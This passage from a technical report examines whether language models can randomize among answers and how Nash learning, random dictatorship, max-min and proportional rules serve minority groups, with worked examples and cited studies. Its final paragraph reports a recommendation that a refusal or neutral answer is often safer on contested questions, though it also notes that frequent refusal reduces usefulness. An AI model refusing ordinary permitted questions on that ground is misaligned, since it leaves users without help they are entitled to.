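Post-training accounts for much of this failure. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow users' requests. Each model drew 200 samples from each of five stated distributions. The samples were scored by total variation distance, the share of probability on the wrong outcomes, where 0 is a perfect match.

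| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The pretrained models were not reliable samplers either, and all of them failed on both of the more complex five-way distributions. OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of training. Its distance rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training with DPO, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training Qwen2.5 on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, without instructions, didn't increase its error.

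These stages build on each other, so the figures don't show how much each would contribute alone. The error had already risen after the first stage, before any human preference data was used. Mistral's developers also describe its post-training as imitation of examples, without RLHF. So reward maximization is not the only cause, and replacing it with Nash learning might not restore the ability to randomize.

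Studies based on sampled answers can't easily separate the model's own probabilities from the effects of decoding. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoids this by calculating the probabilities directly. The prompt asks for a random integer between 1 and N. For each integer, Ansari multiplies the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, and adds up the results for the number's common spellings. Without the stopping probability, the figure for 1 would include the probability of every answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

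For N = 30, the instruction-tuned model was less uniform than the base model in all 15 pairs. The smallest increase in total variation distance from uniform was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, for gemma-3-4b, which gave 17 with a probability of more than 99.9 percent after tuning. Cutting off the least likely tokens during decoding, as is common, added a median of only 0.035 to this distance, so most of the concentration was already in the models' probabilities.

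A tuned model can favor a different number from its pretrained version. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 17.8 percent. After tuning, it answered 15 with a probability of 99.3 percent and almost never answered 17. The tuned models also avoided multiples of 10 and almost never gave 1 or N. The language of the prompt can also change the answer. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost every request for a coin toss with "Tails" in Chinese, English and Spanish, but favored "Heads" in French.

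### Asking for a description of the distribution

Models describe distributions much better than they sample from them. Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on GPT-4o. With eight, they requested one sample at a time, and the average distances from the target distributions were between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt included a warning about the model's bias or steps for sampling. With the other two, they requested the whole distribution, either as a list of examples or as stated probabilities, and the distance fell to 0.03.

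A developer can use this ability by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then letting ordinary software draw one. Researchers call this kind of prompt *verbalized sampling*. In its version, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) asks for a set number of responses and the estimated probability of each "relative to the full distribution".

The method also works on real opinions. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of the American public. The distance from the real results was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 simulated people and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers in a single response.

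The evidence is more mixed for open-ended writing. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a prompt that asks for unlikely responses. The prompt increased diversity in all four models, but lowered the quality score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling covered about as many different answers as asking the model for all of them at once, or fewer.

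Verbalized sampling is also a poor way to recover a trained equilibrium. Nash learning changes how often the model gives each answer but doesn't train it to report those frequencies, and the results above show how much reported and actual frequencies can differ. Software that samples from the model's stated probabilities might therefore produce a different mixture from the one the model learned.

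### Training models to randomize

An early method is to fine-tune a model to give each valid answer its target probability. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) did this with three models in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*. When the models were asked for a random number from 1 to 10, the entropy of their answers was between 1.07 and 1.88 before training and between 2.28 and 2.30 afterwards, out of a maximum of 2.30. The training changed less than 0.1 percent of the parameters. Models trained on five kinds of request, such as for names or dates, also gave more varied answers to a sixth kind that was not in their training.

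Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that this kind of fine-tuning harmed the general abilities of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, while Zhang and colleagues reported no loss of usefulness. The studies used different models and targets, so it's unclear how common the harm is. Arabi and colleagues instead used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Giving the whole group one score for how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every answer then gets the same reward and none is above average.

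Their solution is to score each answer separately. The reward for an answer x is

2 · (target probability of x − share of the other answers in the group that are also x)

Suppose the target is 51 percent A and 49 percent B, and a group of 64 answers contains 40 A's and 24 B's. Each A gets a score of about −0.22 and each B about +0.25, so training makes B more likely. In the paper's example of a coin that should land on heads 0.5 percent of the time, training lowered the probability of heads from 67.8 percent to 4.1 percent, which is still about eight times the target. The best method without training removed only 19 percent of the model's overall error.

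*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to categories of longer answers, such as the language in which a model writes the solution to a math problem. It combines a reward for correct answers with one for matching the target shares. With the correctness reward alone, the model came to write mostly in Chinese on one math benchmark and mostly in Spanish on another, though it had started with a nearly even split among five languages.

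These methods need a target, and Nash learning doesn't provide one in advance. In principle, a developer could list the possible recommendations for a prompt, collect preferences between them, calculate the equilibrium as in the earlier examples, and train the model to match it. But each prompt would need its own list and comparisons.

Rare answers are a problem for any method that learns from a model's own samples. Kulkarni and colleagues note that training can't directly reward a category that is missing from the group of sampled answers. If the model gives a category 1 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups of 16 answers won't contain it. They therefore trained the model on examples in all five languages before reinforcement learning. The practical version of Nash-MD also learns only from the model's own answers, so it may be slow to find a minority's preferred answer if the starting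 model rarely gives it.

### Implications for a trained equilibrium policy

None of these studies tested a model known to have been trained with Nash learning. Their results don't show that such a model's mixture would be wrong, because the model wouldn't have to read a distribution from the prompt and follow it. The fine-tuning experiments show that a language model's probabilities can match a mixture almost exactly, as do pretrained models such as OLMo-2-7B, which came within 0.063 of a uniform distribution over 30 integers.

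The label and position biases are a bigger concern because they directly change the output probabilities. Suppose a prompt lists answers a, b and c, and the model has learned the 50/20/30 equilibrium from the first example in this report. If a position bias doubles the odds of whichever answer comes first, and a comes first, the model gives a 67 percent of the time, b 13 percent and c 20 percent. A rival who always answers c then wins 53 percent of comparisons. Shuffling the order for each user nearly removes the bias, since the probabilities average 49/21/30 across the three possible first answers. This calculation assumes the bias is the same size for every answer, but real biases vary by model, letter and language.

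Even when a question doesn't list its options, its wording may affect the answers. Jang and colleagues reduced the distance between a model's answers and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description. Some of the variety in the answers therefore came from the prompts. If a trained policy is sensitive to prompts in the same way, two users who ask the same question in different words may face different mixtures, even if the average over all users is close to the equilibrium.

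OLMo-2's sampling error rose at every stage of post-training, so a mixture that a model acquires through Nash learning could become more concentrated if the developer then trains the model in other ways. Reasoning before answering could also concentrate the mixture, because the final answer then depends on the arguments the model writes, and in Foster's experiments those arguments usually favored one option.

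A developer can check for these problems without asking the model to randomize. For short answers, Ansari's calculation gives the exact mixture for a prompt, and repeating it with the options reordered or the question reworded shows how stable the mixture is. For long answers, the developer has to sample the same prompt many times and group the responses by recommendation. Estimating one recommendation's share to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,100 samples if the share is near one half.

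## What a lottery over answers gives to minorities

A model that reproduces its equilibrium mixture exactly may still serve a minority badly, because the equilibrium depends on the margins between answers, not on how many people want each one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* treats a mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, on the grounds that a model with a single response can suppress them. One way to check whether a mixed equilibrium preserves them is to fix a population and count how often each group gets the answers it wants.

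### Four rules for one population

Suppose everyone ranks three answers in one of these ways:

| Share of the population | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 20% | C | A | B |

Of these people, 65 percent prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 55 percent prefer C to A, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. No single group is a majority. These figures are hand calculations, not results from a paper.

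Reward maximization always gives B if raters compare all pairs equally often and there is no penalty. B wins 57.5 percent of its comparisons, A wins 55 percent and C wins 37.5 percent. B has the highest win rate because it beats C so heavily, although it loses to A by 35 to 65.

The equilibrium of Nash learning, by the margin rule, gives A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent.

Random dictatorship draws a person at random and picks their first choice, so it picks A 45 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 20 percent.

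A *max-min rule* chooses the lottery that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Applying it requires a number for how much each group values each answer. If everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last, the three groups' utilities for any answer add up to 1.5, so no lottery can give every group more than 0.5. Choosing each answer a third of the time gives every group exactly 0.5, whatever the groups' sizes.

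In the next table, the first figure in each cell is how often people get their first choice, and the second is how often they get their last choice.

| Group | Reward maximization | Nash equilibrium | Random dictatorship | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (A, B, C) | 0% / 0% | 60% / 30% | 45% / 20% | 33% / 33% |
| 35% (B, C, A) | 100% / 0% | 10% / 60% | 35% / 45% | 33% / 33% |
| 20% (C, A, B) | 0% / 100% | 30% / 10% | 20% / 35% | 33% / 33% |
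| Everyone | 35% / 20% | 36.5% / 36.5% | 36.5% / 31.8% | 33% / 33% |

The equilibrium helps the 20 percent group, which always gets its last choice under reward maximization. It hurts the 35 percent group, which goes from always getting its first choice to getting its last choice 60 percent of the time. The 20 percent group's favorite also appears three times as often as B, the 35 percent group's favorite. B is rare because its probability depends on the margin between C and A, which is only 10 points.

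No rival beats the equilibrium, but here it ties with the policy that always gives B. The 35 percent group prefers the equilibrium's answer in 5 percent of comparisons, the 45 percent group in 65 percent, and the 20 percent group in 95 percent. Weighted by group size, these average exactly 50 percent. Rivals can beat the other two lotteries. Always giving A beats random dictatorship by about 54 to 46, and always giving B beats the max-min lottery by 55 to 45.

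With the assumed utilities, the worst-off group averages 0 under reward maximization, 0.25 under the equilibrium, 0.425 under random dictatorship and 0.5 under the max-min rule. The population average is highest under reward maximization (0.575) and lowest under the equilibrium and the max-min rule (both 0.5).

The max-min result depends on the utility scale. If the 20 percent group got half as much utility from every answer (0.5, 0.25 and 0), the max-min lottery would give C 58 percent of the time, A 33 percent and B 8 percent. The max-min rule therefore gives a group more of what it wants if it is harder to please. A developer has no reliable way to compare satisfaction between people.

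Developers can train language models towards this kind of goal with a method called MaxMin-RLHF. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares a newer method with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, varying the size of the minority and reporting minority and majority scores separately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that methods of this type generally require data on which group each rater belongs to, which developers often don't have.

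### Misreporting and compromise

People can also influence the outcome of these rules by misstating their preferences. Suppose the 35 percent group claims to rank C first, then B, then A. C then beats both A and B by 55 to 45, and the equilibrium policy always gives C. The group loses its 10 percent chance of getting B, but it also avoids A, which it previously got 60 percent of the time. If A is worth nothing to the group, it gains from the lie when C is worth more than about a seventh as much to it as B.

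Under random dictatorship, the same lie would only replace B with C, so the group would be worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes random dictatorship as strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. It cites Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous wishes when people can have any preferences. It also shows that a single model that answers randomly can reproduce a random dictatorship on average, so a developer wouldn't need a separate model for each person.

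The main weakness of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything below people's first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. If people value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0, always giving C would give everyone 0.9. Random dictatorship never gives C, so everyone averages 0.5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a model in which the ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare under random dictatorship has no upper limit.

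### A 40 percent minority without a cycle

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer answer X and 40 percent prefer answer Y. These preferences don't form a cycle, so the equilibrium policy always gives X, as does reward maximization. If people get a utility of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other, the max-min rule gives each answer half of the time.

| Rule | How often a member of the 40% minority gets Y | Share of everyone who get the answer they prefer |
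|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 60% |
| Reward maximization | 0% | 60% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 52% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% |

The max-min rule would also give Y half of the time if only 1 percent of people wanted it.

Whether the minority has a serious complaint depends on whether the same people lose every time. Suppose someone asks 20 questions, each dividing the population 60 to 40. If they are always in the minority, the equilibrium never gives them the answer they prefer, while random dictatorship gives it to them 8 times on average. The chance that random dictatorship never does is about 1 in 27,000. If a different 40 percent is in the minority each time, a typical person gets their preferred answer an average of 12 times from the equilibrium and 10.4 times from random dictatorship. A lottery therefore protects a lasting minority, such as a religious group, but gives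 people whose disagreements change from one question to the next their preferred answer less often.

### A guarantee for the average person

The strongest theorem in favor of Nash learning concerns average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, ask how much average utility a method loses because it learns only from comparisons. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person chooses an answer with utility u over one with utility v with probability

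1 / (1 + exp(−κ(u − v)))

where κ (kappa) measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At κ = 5, people pick an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 more than 99 percent of the time, but a gap of 0.2 gives only a 73 percent preference. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to each person separately instead of to the whole population.

A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is

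(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10. The proof is short:

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility.
2. The formula for a person's choices is steepest when the two utilities are equal, and it flattens as the gap grows. So the probability of choosing u over v exceeds 1/2 by at most κ(u/4 − ℓv), where κ/4 is the slope of the curve at a gap of 0 and κℓ is its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1.
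3. Averaging over people and answers shows that a quarter of the equilibrium policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's.
4. The ratio between the two averages is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above.

When each person supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, Nash learning is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no method can guarantee a lower distortion. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, reward maximization has a distortion of at least about κ when κ is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

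With such a limit, the distortion of reward maximization can grow exponentially with κ. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, P, Q and R, in which raters mostly compare P and Q with R, but the starting model almost never gives R, so the developer can choose only between P and Q. In a version with κ = 10, calculated by hand, nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from R, 0.1 from P and 0 from Q, while 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from Q and 0 from P and R. Q then beats R slightly more often than P does, so reward maximization favors Q, which benefits only that tiny minority, though P's average utility is 500 times as high. Nash learning favors P because it uses the direct comparison between P and Q, in which 73 percent of people choose P.

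The theorem is about everyone's combined utility, so it doesn't guarantee anything to a particular group. In the 60 to 40 population, if people get 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, always answering X gives an average utility of 0.6. No policy does better, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though 40 percent of people get nothing.

The population used to prove the lower bound also has a neglected minority. At κ = 5, this minority could be 2.5 percent of people, who get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other, while everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from every other. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, and the rest vote against it only 51 percent of the time, so the votes split evenly in every comparison. The special answer has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the votes.

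### Guarantees for groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups of users. In their example, there are two answers and two equally common types of user, and each type likes a different answer. Any fixed lottery over the answers gives an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that conditions on the user's type can reach 1.

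Their method, GLHF, uses information about users, such as their settings, to decide which lottery each one gets. The developer names the groups in advance, and one person can belong to several. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group.
2. When a person supplies a comparison, it combines the lotteries of all the groups to which that person belongs, according to their weights. In one version, it draws one of the two answers from this combined lottery and the other at random.
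3. It uses the result to update the lotteries and weights of those groups.
4. After training, each user gets the average of the combined lotteries that the algorithm would have used for them at each step.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed lottery beats this policy by more than a small margin in any group. Under the same assumptions about utilities, each group then gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favorite answer and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the 45/35/20 population, a developer who knew each user's group could give everyone their first choice.

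The guarantee covers only groups that the developer names, and knowing a user's group doesn't improve the worst case if membership is unrelated to preferences.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person from that person's ratings. The next table shows the distortion for the group that fared worst. A distortion of 1 means that the group did as well as it would under its own best fixed lottery.

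| Method | Worst group, coffee ratings | Worst group, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, choosing a coffee completely at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning gave the population higher average utility than random choice, but it left several groups worse off. This is the most direct evidence that a policy that is good on average can harm a minority.

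In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The even lottery did badly there partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Both studies are small and exploratory, and they trained lotteries over fixed lists instead of training language models. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data.

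### Proportional rules

A developer who doesn't know the users' groups can still try to give each answer a probability close to its share of first choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes making each answer's probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other answer. In the 45/35/20 population, the lowest win rates are 45 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 20 percent for C, so this rule gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship. In the 60 to 40 population, it gives X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent.

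These populations are favorable cases, because the lowest win rates add up to 100 percent. In the population where half rank the answers A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, every comparison is a tie, so all three answers have a lowest win rate of 50 percent. The rule gives each answer a third of the time, though nobody ranks C first. C happens to be the compromise that random dictatorship misses. In general, the rule guarantees each answer at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the lowest win rates. Here that sum is 150 percent, so the guarantee is two thirds of the answer's share.

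This guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its share in every population. For 100 answers, the limit is 2 percent of that share.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because a rule that always picks the majority winner never gives Y in the 60 to 40 population.

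*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* measures proportionality by the smallest ratio between an answer's probability and its share of first choices. A score of 1 is an exact match, and 0 means that some group's favorite never appears. The equilibrium in the 45/35/20 population scores 0.29, because B has a probability of 10 percent but 35 percent of first choices.

In one experiment, the methods chose among 20 films using rankings from 1,297 people. Reward maximization and Nash learning both scored 0, and their choices beat a randomly chosen film 78 and 77 percent of the time. The proportional rule scored 0.49, and its choices beat a random film 60 percent of the time. The proportional rule was also harder to manipulate. On average, a group that misreported its preferences could raise its favorite's probability by 6.1 points under reward maximization, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points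 under a version of the proportional rule that leans slightly towards the majority winner.

The results for a language model were weaker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.09 when trained with the proportional rule on questions about favorite colors, and 0 when trained with DPO. A score of 0.09 means that at least one color still appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. On general instructions with simulated judges, the proportional rule scored 0.50 and DPO 0.38 when the groups liked different styles. When the groups differed in expertise, the proportional rule scored 0.14 and DPO 0.13.

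### Sets of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with several weighted ones and train a separate policy on each. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

Three reward models, each following one group's ranking and weighted by that group's share, would be perfectly calibrated for the 45/35/20 population. Each model has a consistent ranking, but together they represent the cycle, which a single score per answer cannot do. Choosing a model at random by weight and giving its top-ranked answer produces the same lottery as random dictatorship.

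A fairly small set is enough for approximate calibration. If each reward model copied one randomly chosen person, 25 of them would typically reproduce any percentage to within 10 points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views at a limited loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that the earlier ones leave.

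Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several ratings per comparison, using versions of Llama-3-8B. In many cases, sets of two to four reward models matched the split of votes on new prompts better than any single model that always picks a side could. This is a fairly weak test, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60 to 40 split. The researchers didn't train a policy for each reward model, but the reward models did rank 100 sampled answers to the same prompt differently.

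Calibration on pairs doesn't ensure that the set of reward models represents people's first choices. In the earlier example, half the population ranks the answers A, C, B and half ranks them B, C, A. Every pair of answers splits this population 50-50, so two reward models with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would match every pairwise percentage. A developer who sampled from the two resulting policies would give C half the time, although it is nobody's first choice, and would never give B, which is the first choice of half the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking raters to rank more than two answers.

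### Competition between models

Research on diverse preferences also uses Nash equilibria to predict how competing models would behave, rather than as a rule for satisfying a population. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies several language models that run social media accounts and compete for attention. Each model chooses how much weight to give the views of each group of people. It benefits from appealing to large groups, and is penalized both for mixing contradictory views and for resembling its competitors.

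Wang and colleagues derive a formula for an equilibrium in which every model gives some weight to every group. With two models, no penalty for contradiction, and equal importance for audience size and for differing from competitors, the formula gives groups of 45, 35 and 20 percent exactly those weights. If differing from competitors matters half as much, the weights become 57, 37 and 7 percent. At 0.4 times the importance, the smallest group's weight falls to zero, so every model ignores it. (These figures are hand calculations from the formula.)

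To estimate how much the groups' views conflict, Wang and colleagues trained or reused models that imitate groups divided by political leaning, region or personality. They calculated the equilibrium for many settings, and in some, a group got less than 5 percent of the weight from every model. This happened even to the largest group in one dataset, because its views conflicted most with the others'. Increasing the reward for differing from competitors largely prevented this exclusion in their main example. The results are calculated from an assumed payoff, and no models competed for an audience.

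### Arguments about lotteries

People who defend a lottery usually argue that it gives people a fair chance beforehand, even though some are disappointed afterwards. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), which studies how to divide goods that arrive one at a time, separates these two standards. It calls a method fair *ex ante* if people's expected shares are fair, and fair *ex post* if every division that the random draw can produce is fair. It proves that randomizing doesn't improve the ex post guarantees possible in its setting, because some method without randomness can match them. If the same holds for a model's answers, a lottery can only be fairer ex ante.

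Even by this standard, the Nash equilibrium is hard to defend. Random dictatorship gives each person the same chance of deciding the answer, and the max-min lottery gives each group the same expected utility. The equilibrium does neither. In the 45/35/20 population, the 35 percent group gets its favorite answer 10 percent of the time, so its members don't have an equal chance of deciding the answer.

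Lotteries are also most convincing when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Two patients who need the same kidney can't both have it, so drawing lots may be the fairest way to choose. But a chatbot that gives answer A to one user can still give B to the next. Scarcity matters only when one answer has to serve many people, such as when a model writes a paragraph for a school textbook.

Another objection is that a lottery treats similar people differently. If two members of the 35 percent group ask the same question, they get different answers 54 percent of the time under the equilibrium and 63.5 percent of the time under random dictatorship. This doesn't matter much if they asked for a story, but if they asked whether to accept a settlement from their landlord, one of them may be worse off purely by chance. Reward maximization treats the two alike, but it also gives the whole 20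 percent group its last choice every time. A company could make the draw once per account so that each user gets consistent answers, but a user with an unlucky draw would then be stuck with it.

The process of learning from preferences can also be unfair. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group, and that reward maximization fails this test because it averages the preferences of different groups into one objective. The paper uses controlled data and acknowledges that its results may not generalize. The argument also applies to Nash learning, because its preference function averages over the population. In the 60 to 40 population, that average is enough to exclude Y.

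Personalization avoids the lottery by giving each user the answer they are likely to want. In the 60 to 40 population, random dictatorship gives majority users their preferred answer 60 percent of the time and minority users theirs 40 percent of the time. A system that correctly guessed users' preferences more than 60 percent of the time in both groups would serve each group better than the lottery, and would please more people than always giving X. The coffee study supports personalization, at least when the groups are known and predict people's tastes.

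However, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can create echo chambers, reinforce biases and increase polarization, which is partly why they prefer a small set of reward models. They also note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so a system that relies on demographic groups may misjudge many users. Such a system also has to collect personal information.

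Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use a set of policies. The system can show all their answers or combine them into a consensus statement, choose the policy that matches a preference the user has stated, or draw a policy at random. They recommend showing several answers for open-ended advice and policy debates, where a user can compare them. In the 45/35/20 population, showing all three answers would give everyone their first choice, but everyone would have more to read. Halpern and colleagues consider random draws most useful for creative work such as stories and images, where variety is valuable and an unwanted answer does little harm.

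For highly contested questions, they don't recommend mirroring the population, because a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that a neutral-looking answer can still frame the question in a biased way, and that refusing too often makes a model less useful.
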